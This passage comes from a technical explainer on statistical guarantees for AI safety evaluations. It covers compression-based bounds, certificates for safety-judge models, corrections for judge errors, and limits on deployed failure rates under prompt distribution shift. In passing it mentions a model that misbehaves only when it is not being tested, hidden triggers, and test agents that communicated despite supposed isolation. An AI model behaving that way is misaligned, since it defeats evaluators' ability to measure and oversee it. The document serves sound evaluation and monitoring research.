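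Their bound also explains why the number of weights can predict the gap poorly. A trained model's "rate-distortion dimension" is roughly the number of extra bits needed each time the permitted error halves. If training always leaves a million weights close to a particular 20-dimensional surface, the dimension is about 20. With L = 1 and n = 10,000 examples, the bound is 13.6 points, although the formula holds only when n is large enough.

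Bounds based on conditional mutual information (CMI) can fail too. In 2024 Attias and colleagues constructed a simple learning problem in which every accurate method reveals much of its training data, so the bound does not shrink as the number of training examples, n, grows. The number of weights in their problem grows faster than n⁴. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) project the model onto a single random direction and add noise before measuring the CMI. With the problem's constants set to 1, their bound is 8/√n, or 0.08 for 10,000 examples, on a loss that ranges from −1 to 1.

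They also show that any learning method on this problem has a compressed version with nearly the same average gap. No observer can reliably pick out a substantial share of the training data from this compressed version. Memorized examples in a model therefore do not prove that its gap is large. But the compressed version may perform worse than the original, so the result does not show that developers could have trained an equally good model without memorization.

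*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) uses a bound of the same form for models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). For simple linear and self-attention models, it derives explicit formulas for how the gap depends on the system's size and data, which the lossless bound could not provide.

All these results limit an average over possible datasets. Sefidgaran and colleagues' 2022 paper also has a version for the dataset at hand, with a slightly different measure of distortion. With probability at least 1 − β,

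gap ≤ √(2σ² · (rate* + ln(1/β))/n) + d.

Here rate* is the largest rate under any joint distribution of data and models whose KL divergence from the true one is at most ln(1/β), or 3.0 nats for β = 5%. For the developers who overfit completely on one sample in 20, the distribution restricted to those bad samples is exactly ln 20 = 3.0 nats from the full one, so rate* accounts for them even though they hardly affect the average. Higher confidence also loosens the bound only logarithmically in 1/β. But to compute rate*, developers would have to know how their training process behaves on datasets they never drew.

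### A prior that favours short codes

Compression-based PAC-Bayes bounds avoid that problem by basing their penalty on the length of an actual file. They use a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, that gives every possible model its own string of bits. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no string is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111. If each string of length ℓ in such a code has weight 2^(−ℓ), the weights add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. They can therefore serve as a prior, in which each additional bit halves a model's probability.

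The proof divides the permitted error β among the models according to this prior. A model with a code of ℓ bits gets a share of β · 2^(−ℓ), and Hoeffding's inequality then gives the description-length bound again, with the length of the model's code in place of the bits of feedback:

R ≤ score + √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n).

Because the shares add up to at most β, all the limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − β, including the limit for whichever model training selects. The penalty ℓ ln 2 is the KL divergence from the prior to a distribution that always picks that model, so the result belongs to the PAC-Bayes family.

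Lamb and colleagues use a recent form of this bound. To make their codes prefix-free, they add a short header giving the file's length, so a 100-bit file takes up 111 bits. With 10,000 examples, the square-root formula gives a margin of 6.3 points. Lamb and colleagues instead use a formula equivalent to inverting the binary KL, which is much tighter when failures are rare. If the model makes no errors on the 10,000 examples, its certified failure rate is at most 0.85%.

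The bound makes no assumption about the training method, so developers may try several configurations and keep the best, as long as the file records their choice. For eight configurations, this takes 3 bits. Everything else needed to rebuild the model from the file must be independent of the certification data, including the original model if the file describes only a change to it. This condition fails if the original model was trained on the certification examples, so contamination undermines these certificates too.

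Lamb and colleagues define "functional distortion" as the change in failure rate when a model's weights are rounded. An evaluator can measure the average change on the sample by running both versions, which isn't possible for a difference between gaps. The certificate uses the rounded model's own score, so it needs no separate allowance d but covers only the rounded model. Developers who release the full-precision version have no certificate for it.

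### From image classifiers to language models

The hard part has always been making the file small enough. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017 by searching for a distribution over its weights that minimized a PAC-Bayes bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) then used standard compression software on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of more than 1.2 million images. The bounds were non-vacuous but, in the paper's words, "far from tight".

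The paper estimates how much more compression a useful bound would need. For a network with 10% error on its training images and 30% on test images, the square-root formula would give an error bound of about 37% if the network were compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size the researchers had achieved. At ten times that size, the bound would be about 94%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that a better compression method had lowered the bound for one ImageNet classifier to 40.9% by 2022.

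Language models brought two further problems. The words within a document depend on one another, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, also has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing.

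To get a small file, they trained networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, by adjusting only a short list of numbers. A random projection turned that list into changes to 124 million randomly initialized weights. The projection and the starting weights were fixed in advance, so only the list had to go in the file. The resulting bound on the share of wrong next-token predictions was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, though a very weak one.

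The restriction also damaged the model. On held-out text, the compressed network needed an average of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained network and 15.62 for random guessing. Yet the compression bound was lower for the compressed network, at 12.12 bits, than for the normal one, at a vacuous 70.76. Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed network often wrote ungrammatical text. They wanted to show that language models learn regularities that carry over to new text, and a weak bound was enough for that. A developer choosing between the two networks would have learned much more from the held-out results than from the bounds.

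*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) raised the sample size by counting tokens instead of documents. The larger sample made milder compression sufficient, and the bounds extended to models with 70 billion parameters. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that the resulting guarantee is different, because it concerns what would happen if each next token were drawn again while the text before it stayed the same. It does not limit the error on new documents, so an evaluator could not use it to certify a model's behaviour on new prompts.

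Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 3 bits per parameter, the file comes to about 0.1 nats per training token. In their typical example, the bound allows a gap of 1.8 nats per token on top of a training loss of about 2 nats, while random guessing would give a loss of about 11. Rounding the weights accounts for only about 0.1 of the 1.8 nats. Larger models have tighter bounds because rounding raises their loss less and their loss varies less.

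In their 2026 work on safety judges, Lamb and colleagues return to whole examples, each a prompt with its response, but count only the bits needed to describe a small adaptation to an existing judge. The file for a judge with 8 billion parameters can then be under 100 bits. The bound certifies how often the judge mislabels responses, but not how often the monitored model gives unsafe ones.

### Does The Alignment Bottleneck help with evaluation?

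Bits also limit how much developers can learn from human feedback. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a channel that runs from what people want, through their internal judgement, to the feedback they give. The channel's capacity C is the most information that can get through. If there are M equally likely goals and an action suits only one of them, the chance of a wrong action is at least

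1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M.

With 1,024 goals and a capacity of 3 bits, at least 60% of actions are wrong. More training examples do not lower this limit, because they do not add information to the feedback about the current goal. Repeated independent feedback about the same goal could lower it, but that would amount to a channel with a higher capacity.

Cao pairs this lower limit with a PAC-Bayes upper limit and uses the same capacity, C, to control the upper limit's penalty. For m training examples, the limit on the expected KL divergence includes m·C. The PAC-Bayes formula divides the divergence by 2m, so m cancels and the margin never falls below √(C/2). This is 59 points at 1 bit, and the bound is vacuous at 3 bits. The actual divergence may be much smaller, but to use that smaller value, developers would have to measure it directly, and the capacity would add nothing.

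The two limits apply to the same failure rate only if the training data come from the artificial mixture of goals used to derive the lower limit, and the loss developers can observe matches the loss they care about. Cao leaves measuring capacity to future work. The paper gives evaluators a reason to doubt that human labels fully capture what people want, but it does not provide a new certificate or a way to improve an existing one.

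### Choosing between the bounds

The chat model's developers need only a split-sample bound if the model is frozen and they can draw fresh prompts. With 10,000 fresh prompts and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, compared with 0.85% for a 100-bit file and the same number of reused examples. A compression bound for the whole chat model would be too loose to be useful, because the model's file would be billions of bits long.

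Compression bounds become relevant when labelled data are scarce. Suppose developers have n labelled examples for adapting a judge. They can train on half and test on the other half, or train on all of them and pay for the file. If both judges make no errors on the examples that count toward their limits, the limits are about

- 2 ln(1/β)/n for the held-out half, and
- (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/β))/n for the compression bound.

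These are equal when ℓ = log₂(1/β), which is 4.3 bits at 95% confidence, whatever the value of n. With a longer file, the held-out half gives the better certificate unless the extra training data make the judge sufficiently better. For 1,000 examples and a 100-bit file, the square-root margins are 5.5 points for the held-out half and 20.0 for the compression bound, so the second judge's error rate would have to be 14.5 points lower to compensate. Extra training data help most when there are few examples, but that is also when each bit of file length adds most to the compression bound's margin.

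A compression bound is also an option when the data have already shaped the model and developers cannot get more. Suppose the chat model's developers read all its failures on 10,000 prompts, then add 50 words to its standing instructions, chosen from a list of 1,024 words fixed beforehand. A bound based on how much feedback they received is vacuous because they read the prompts themselves, but the addition takes only 500 bits to write down. If nothing else about the model changed and it now passes all 10,000 prompts, its failure rate is at most 3.4% with 95% confidence. About 90 fresh prompts without a failure would establish the same limit, so the compression bound makes sense only if developers cannot get even that many.

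Unlike held-out bounds, compression bounds can also help explain why a model generalizes. Rate-distortion bounds are useful mainly for this purpose. They show how a model can absorb a lot of data and still have a small generalization gap, but an evaluator can rarely calculate the rate or the distortion.

Lamb and colleagues explicitly exclude distribution shift from their guarantee, and neither a shorter file nor a fresh sample solves that problem. A judge certified on one chat model's responses would need a new certificate when the developers release the next version, even if the judge stayed the same.

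## What happened when compression bounds and held-out bounds were compared on safety judges?

Safety judges are a favourable case for compression bounds because labelled examples are scarce and developers can make a very small change to teach a new policy to an existing guard model (a language model already trained to label responses as safe or unsafe). In November 2026, Lamb and colleagues computed compression certificates for such judges and compared them with held-out bounds.

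In this set-up, a fixed generator (the model under supervision) answers prompts from a fixed distribution, and people label the answers safe or unsafe. The judge trains on n labelled examples. Its error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source, with misses and false alarms counting equally. The 95% certificate for this error rate comes from the same n examples that trained the judge.

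### Shrinking a judge's training to 80 bits

LoRA, a popular method for adapting language models, freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction BA. Training changes only A and B, which are much smaller matrices and together form the "adapter". On BeaverTails, the largest of the study's four benchmarks, LoRA adapters still took up 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or about 3 to 93 bits per training example.

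Lamb and colleagues therefore used TinyLoRA, an earlier method that fixes the directions in which the model can change and learns only how far to move along them. In its smallest form, a single number controls all the corrections in one layer. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so training sets only 32 numbers.

The next step rounds each number to 2 bits, which leaves only the values −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a scale factor. The 32 numbers take up 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale factor for each layer adds 512, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues' own variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale factor for the whole model, which reduces the total to 80 bits. The final file also records the random seed and a few settings, and compression software shortens it where possible.

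The certified limit U is the largest error rate that satisfies

kl(training error‖U) ≤ [ℓ ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)] / n,

where ℓ is the length of the file in bits, including the header that gives its length. Suppose a judge mislabels 15% of its training examples. Ignoring the seed and settings, the limits for the smallest and largest benchmarks would be as follows.

| Adapter | Bits before header | Limit with 792 examples | Limit with 300,567 examples |
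|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per number, one scale | 80 | 34% | 15.8% |
| 4 bits per number, one scale | 144 | 40% | 16.0% |
| 2 bits per number, 32 scales | 576 | 65% | 17.0% |

### Results for five guard models

The study used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the five models. Test errors come from examples not used in training.

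| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The certificates for ordinary LoRA were vacuous on every benchmark. LoRA-GT gave the tightest certificates throughout, and on BeaverTails they were 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points above the test error. On Egida the gap was 19 to 24 points. The size of the guard model affected the certificates much less than the length of the adapter file did. On BeaverTails, for example, the Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters both had a certificate of 17.4%.

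Obtaining the certificates reduced the judges' accuracy. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges. Most of this increase was present before rounding, so it came mainly from training so few parameters.

The BeaverTails certificates also assume 300,567 independent examples, but the dataset does not contain that many. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes 333,963 labelled rows that cover only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs and 16,851 distinct prompts, so each prompt appears in about 20 rows on average. If only one row per prompt counted as independent evidence, the error limit for the 80-bit judge with a 15% training error would rise from 15.8% to about 18.5%.

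The labels also contain errors. Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. If annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 10% of the time. A perfect judge would then appear to be wrong about 10% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates computed from imperfect human labels measure a judge's agreement with the annotators rather than its accuracy.

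### Why more compression can loosen the bound

Across the LoRA-GT adapters, rounding to 4 bits per number raised the error on the training examples by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and rounding to 2 bits raised it by 6.5. At 2 bits, many small numbers become zero. Lamb and colleagues made the increase smaller by searching for a better scale factor, which preserves more of the small numbers but reduces the size of the largest ones. Without this search, the increase at 2 bits averaged 12.5 points.

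For any rounded model, each bit saved lowers the limit less when there are more examples. In the worked example, going from 4 bits to 2 lowers it by about 6 percentage points with 792 examples but by only 0.2 points with 300,567. On a dataset as large as BeaverTails, even half a point of extra error would outweigh the saving. The measured results followed this pattern. On average, the tightest certificates came from 2 bits on Egida and OpenAI Moderation and from 4 bits on Aegis and BeaverTails.

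### How much data held-out bounds needed

Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computed a binary-KL bound on the held-out part. When they held out very little, the compression bounds were tighter on every benchmark, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became tighter once they held out about 10% of the data on those two benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

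These percentages correspond to only about 80 examples for Egida, 130 for OpenAI Moderation and 290 for Aegis. If a judge mislabels 12 of 79 held-out examples, the binary-KL limit on its error rate is 27%, lower than the 34% limit for an 80-bit adapter with a similar training error on all 792 examples.

The exact binomial limit for the same 12 errors is even lower, at 23%, so using it would have favored held-out data even more. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* reports a similar result for datasets of about 30 to 60 points. It numerically optimized both the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound for simple artificial tasks. The optimized bounds were competitive with binary-KL held-out bounds but looser than the exact binomial bound.

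Held-out bounds also let developers use a more accurate judge, because the adapter can be any size. On Egida's 196 test examples, the best LoRA judges made between 17 and 22 errors. This gives binary-KL limits of about 16% to 19%, even after dividing β by six because each judge was the best of six LoRA versions on the test set. The compression certificates for the less accurate LoRA-GT judges were 36.0% to 39.5%. The LoRA limits require 196 additional labels, but they are about half as high as the compression certificates and apply to better judges.

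Choosing a judge by its certificate can also mean choosing a worse one. For Llama Guard 3 1B on Egida, the LoRA-GT version with the tightest certificate had a test error of 20.4%, compared with 16.8% for the version that did best on a held-out tenth of the training data, even though that version trained on fewer examples. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the difference was only 0.8 percentage points.

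Compression certificates are therefore most useful to developers who cannot set aside even a hundred labelled examples for testing. They are valid only if the original guard model was not trained on the certification examples. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that the guard models' training data included these benchmarks.

### From the judge's errors to the model's failure rate

A limit on the judge's errors leads to a limit on the generator's harmful responses only in combination with the share of responses that the judge flags. For every harmful response, the judge either raises a flag or makes a mistake, so

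true harm rate ≤ flagged rate + judge's error rate.

Suppose a chat model's developers have a judge with a certified error rate of at most 17.4% on that model's responses. If the judge flags 1% of responses, as many as 18.4% could be harmful. If it flags none of 1,000 test responses, the rate at which it flags responses in general is at most 0.30%, which limits the true failure rate to 17.7%. This limit is guaranteed with only 90% confidence, because the chances that each of the two bounds is wrong add up. Testing more prompts cannot bring the limit below 17.4%.

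A judge with a lower overall error rate is not necessarily more useful, because that rate combines misses with false alarms. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human majority labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses and had an overall error rate of 10%, while a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, caught only 6% and had an overall error rate of 43%.

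The reported figures imply that about 45% of these responses were harmful. If only 1% had been harmful and both judges had kept the same miss and false-alarm rates, the classifier's error rate would have been about 16%, almost all of it false alarms. Qwen2.5-3B's error rate would have been about 1.5%, even though it would still have missed 94% of the harmful responses. When harmful responses are rare, a judge can therefore be certified as having a low overall error rate while missing almost all of them.

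Measuring the two kinds of mistake separately makes it possible to correct the score. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and a the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is then s·R + a·(1 − R), where R is the true failure rate. Solving for R gives

R = (flagged rate − a)/(s − a).

With the classifier's values, s = 97.4% and a = 16.0%, a flagged rate of 20% corresponds to a true failure rate of about 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in s and a. The paper shows that the correction still works when the share of harmful responses changes, if s and a stay the same.

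When failures are rare, uncertainty about a judge's error rates can make the result uninformative. Suppose the chat model's judge catches 90% of harmful responses, and the developers estimate its false-alarm rate at 1% from 1,000 safe responses. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.31 percentage points, which becomes 0.35 points in the corrected failure rate. This is larger than the 0.30% limit that 1,000 prompts without a failure would give with a perfect judge, and labelling more responses with the judge would not reduce it.

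### Using the judge on another model

The judges' certificates do not apply to a new generator, system prompt or prompt mix, and even under the original conditions they cover less than a reader might assume from the benchmark names. OpenAI Moderation contains only users' prompts, so its certificates cover the judge's ability to recognize harmful requests, not harmful responses. Egida combines responses from ten models, and its certificates cover only the judge's average error rate over that mixture. If the ten models contributed equally, a judge with an average error rate of 36% could be wrong about every response from three of them.

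*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judges' error rates change between models. It checked four judges, including Llama Guard 3, against more than 6,000 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the model and the attack and was often close to chance. However, the sample included only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful.

The correction for s and a can therefore fail when developers measure these rates on one model and apply them to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studied this problem for judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. It cites an earlier analysis in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of web-browsing runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would appear less successful than it is,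 even if its identity is hidden from the judge.

In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points. In 250 repetitions, the corrected scores never put all four agents in the right order. Averaging several verdicts from the same judge does not always solve this, because if the judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of run, averaging makes it wrong more consistently.

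Their preferred remedy is to have people label a random sample of each agent's own results. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's success rate + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample,

where each label is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If people choose the sample at random and label it correctly, the estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. A better judge only makes it more precise. In the same test, this approach kept the largest average error below 0.3 percentage points.

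The same idea works when developers move a safety judge to a new model. The judge has not trained on the new model's responses, so a random labelled sample of them is a held-out set, and the developers can use it to compute a split-sample bound without counting any bits. They can also check directly for misses. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen responses that the judge did not flag and find none harmful, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of all unflagged responses are harmful. For the chat model's developers, this is far more informative than a 17.4% limit on the judge's overall error rate.

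## How far can the deployed failure rate move when the prompts change?

Before release, the new chat model has received no real prompts, so its developers can label only its responses to test prompts. Their certificate bounds R_eval, but its implications for R_dep depend on how much D_dep differs from D_eval.

### How the i.i.d. assumption fails

The assumption can fail in at least six ways, and several of them often occur together.

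- The users may not be the people whose prompts went into the test. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat users into groups by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Models fine-tuned on one group's prompts then answered another group's prompts, in competition with models fine-tuned on that second group. The outsiders lost 88% of these comparisons on average. The comparisons measured the quality of the answers, not their safety.
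- Developers may choose test prompts because they are hard. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, restricted one of its checks to the harmful subsets of its benchmarks. A test made only of harmful prompts also misses some costs. In *False Floors* (2026), the model that did least harm in a pool of 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.
- Prompts drift over time. In one of Seegmiller and Preum's tests, a model trained on early WildChat prompts lost 53% of comparisons on later prompts to a model with more recent training data.
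- Customers may change the standing instructions or the tools. If a bank gives the chat model its own instructions and access to account records, every prompt in the bank's product contains text that no test prompt contained.
- Users and attackers adapt to the model. *False Floors* includes an attack that selects prompt templates adaptively to defeat the signal for recognizing harmful requests. D_dep then depends on the model itself, and two models released to the same people would receive different prompts.
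- Runs may influence one another. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found in August that supposedly isolated test agents had communicated with one another. If one run can affect the next, the number of failures no longer follows a binomial distribution, even when D_eval and D_dep match.

The bounds that follow deal with differences between D_eval and D_dep. They do not repair a loss of independence.

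### Adding an allowance for the shift

Let P_eval(x) and P_dep(x) be the probabilities of prompt x under the two distributions. The model is fixed, so its chance p(x) of an unsafe response to x is the same in both settings, and

R_dep − R_eval = Σ [P_dep(x) − P_eval(x)] · p(x).

Each p(x) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest when the model always fails on the prompts that are more likely in deployment and never fails on the others. In that case, the sum is the total extra probability of those prompts, which is the total variation between the two distributions. Hence

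R_dep ≤ R_eval + total variation.

Suppose the developers draw 3,000 fresh test prompts and see no failures, which limits R_eval to 0.1%. If the total variation is 0.05, R_dep could be as high as 5.1%. A better proof could not lower this figure, because the worst case can occur, for example if a model recognizes tests and misbehaves only outside them.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound based on KL divergence:

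R_dep ≤ R_eval + √(D(D_dep‖D_eval)/2).

A divergence of 0.005 nats gives the same allowance of 5 percentage points. To reduce the allowance to 0.1 points, the divergence would have to be at most 0.000002 nats. If two sources were that similar, somebody would need to read about 1.5 million prompts from one of them before the evidence favoured the right source by 20 to 1.

For rare failures, inverting the binary KL gives a much better result than Pinsker's inequality. Recording only whether each response was unsafe discards information about the prompt, and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence. Therefore

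kl(R_dep‖R_eval) ≤ D(D_dep‖D_eval).

With R_eval at 0.1% and a divergence of 0.005 nats, the largest R_dep that satisfies this bound is 0.56%, compared with 5.1% from Pinsker's inequality. The bound is tighter because KL divergence is large when deployment concentrates on prompts that are very rare in the test. Total variation, which Pinsker's inequality uses, does not distinguish between a common prompt becoming slightly more common and a new prompt appearing.

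### When the test prompts also shaped the model

If the developers have used the test prompts before, the bound needs allowances for both reuse and shift. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, derive one with the change of measure that Xu and Raginsky used. In the real situation, the model meets a test prompt that helped to shape it. In the imaginary situation, it meets an unrelated prompt from deployment. For each test prompt, the KL divergence between these situations is the mutual information between the model and that prompt, plus D(D_eval‖D_dep). For failures counted as 0 or 1, the rest of the proof gives

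|average of (R_dep − score)| ≤ √([I(S;W)/n + D(D_eval‖D_dep)] / 2).

When the mutual information is zero, this bound reduces to Pinsker's allowance with the two distributions swapped in the divergence. Only the mutual-information term shrinks as n grows. With one bit of feedback and a divergence of 0.005 nats, the bound is 5.3 points for 1,000 prompts and 5.0 points for a million. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) derives a bound of the same form for systems that learn from many tasks and concludes that strong guarantees are possible only if the distribution mismatch is small enough.

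The order of the distributions determines when the KL term is infinite. D(D_eval‖D_dep) is infinite if the test source can produce even one prompt that users never send. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2020) calls this a serious disadvantage. It instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite.

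A finite bound can still be loose. Suppose 5% of deployment prompts are of a kind missing from the test source, and the two distributions otherwise match. D(D_eval‖D_dep) is then ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. Under the bound, the failure rate could change by up to 16 percentage points, although the total variation distance is only 0.05, which limits the actual change to 5 points.

### Multiplying by a density ratio

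A different assumption is that no prompt is more than B times as likely in deployment as in the test. The ratio w(x) = P_dep(x)/P_eval(x), called the density ratio, is then at most B for every prompt, and

R_dep = Σ w(x) · P_eval(x) · p(x) ≤ B · R_eval.

With B = 10 and R_eval at most 0.1%, R_dep is at most 1%. This is about a fifth of the limit for a total variation of 0.05, even though B = 10 allows a much larger change in the prompts. For example, deployment could consist entirely of prompts that made up a tenth of the test, which would be a total variation of 0.9.

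The difference matters more as the test grows. The table lists the 95% limits on R_dep under each assumption after a test with no failures.

| Test prompts | No shift | Total variation 0.05 | D(D_dep‖D_eval) = 0.005 nats, binary KL | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.56% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.23% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5.001% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0001% | 0.09% | 0.001% |

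The total-variation limit on the deployed failure rate adds the total variation to R_eval, so once R_eval is far smaller than the total variation, further testing barely lowers the limit. The binary-KL limit keeps falling, but a test a thousand times larger reduces it only by a factor of about six. Only the density-ratio limit falls in proportion to R_eval.

Suppose the 3,000 test prompts cover ten topics equally and a customer uses the chat model for only one of them. B is then 10, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. Applying the rule of three to only the 300 or so prompts on that topic also gives 1%. The limit is ten times higher because the other 2,700 prompts contribute nothing to it. Liu similarly concludes that, in learning, adding tasks only weakly related to the target brings limited benefit.

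The drawback of the density-ratio bound is that a single kind of prompt missing from the test makes B infinite. Developers can set such prompts aside and count them separately. Let u be the share of deployment prompts that are more than B times as likely there as in the test. These contribute at most u to the failure rate, so

R_dep ≤ B · R_eval + u.

The formula combines a factor, B, for prompts that the test covers too thinly with an allowance, u, for prompts it hardly covers at all. With B = 10 and u = 0.1%, the limit on the deployed failure rate is 1.1%.

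No calculation on test results can remove the allowance for missing prompts. Suppose two models behave identically except on kinds of prompt that the test source never produces, where one never fails and the other always does. Tests from that source have the same distribution of results for both models, so any method based on those results gives them the same limits. But their deployed failure rates differ by the share of such prompts in deployment. A valid limit must be at least that large, unless the developers assume something about how the model behaves on prompts they have not tried. Hidden triggers are an extreme case.

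### What domain adaptation theory requires

To use these formulas, developers need the total variation, the KL divergence or B. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked whether shift could be usefully measured from unlabelled examples. They studied classifiers that are trained in a "source" domain and used in a "target" domain, such as a spam filter trained on current users' email and adapted for a new user. The same problem arises when a safety judge is moved from one chat model to another.

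Their first bound adds to the source error twice the total variation and the difference between the correct labels in the two domains. They point out that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Total variation is also stricter than necessary, because it considers every possible set of inputs, including sets unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

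They therefore consider only sets on which two classifiers from a chosen class could disagree. For a safety judge, the class might be every judge that a particular training method could produce. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two domains in how often any two classifiers from the class disagree. Let λ be the smallest total error, source plus target, that any one classifier in the class achieves. Then

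target error ≤ source error + Δ + λ.

To prove this, we can compare the judge with the classifier that achieves λ. The judge's target error is at most that classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target domain. This disagreement rate is at most Δ higher than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no greater than the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

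Developers can estimate Δ by training another classifier to tell unlabelled source examples from unlabelled target examples. The estimate is 1 minus the sum of that classifier's error rates on the two domains. Δ is 5 points if the best classifier of the appropriate kind identifies the domain correctly 52.5% of the time, and 80 points if it is correct 90% of the time.

The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error. This margin depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. The margin is 6.9 points at 95% confidence with a million unlabelled examples from each domain and a VC dimension of 10, which is far lower than a large neural network's.

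To use this bound, an evaluator therefore needs unlabelled deployment examples, a class simple enough for the margin to be small, and a reason to believe that λ is small. Only labels from both domains can test whether it is. If the new chat model's users have different rules about what counts as unsafe, λ may be large even if the responses look the same as before. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) explains that successful adaptation cannot be expected when λ is large. Developers with enough deployment labels to estimate λ well could usually measure the judge's target error directly.

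Other measures of shift are easier to compute but do not limit how high the deployed failure rate can go. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 prompts using numerical representations of their text. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read both text and images on 61 combinations of original and shifted data, and found that answer quality tended to fall as the shift grew. These measures can warn developers of a general decline in quality, but they can easily miss a rare and dangerous kind of prompt.

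### Reweighting the test

If the developers know the density ratios, they can correct the score as well as bound it. Importance weighting estimates R_dep as

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. As in importance sampling, the estimate is correct on average if the test source can produce every deployment prompt.

Suppose half of the 3,000 test prompts are attacks, but attacks make up only 1% of deployment prompts. Within each group, prompts have the same distribution in both settings. Each attack then has a weight of 0.02 and each ordinary prompt a weight of 1.98. If the model fails on 4% of attacks and 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the unweighted score averages 2.05%, while the weighted score averages 0.14%, the true R_dep.

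The cost is a loss of precision, because a few heavily weighted prompts can dominate the result. The usual measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, n_eff is about 1,530. If the proportions are reversed, so that 1% of test prompts and half of deployment prompts are attacks, each of the 30 attacks in the test has a weight of 50 and n_eff is about 119. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) used the formula to check weighted comparisons between language models. Across 120 combinations of method, model pair and dataset, the median n_eff was 90% of the actual sample size, but the lowest was 14%.

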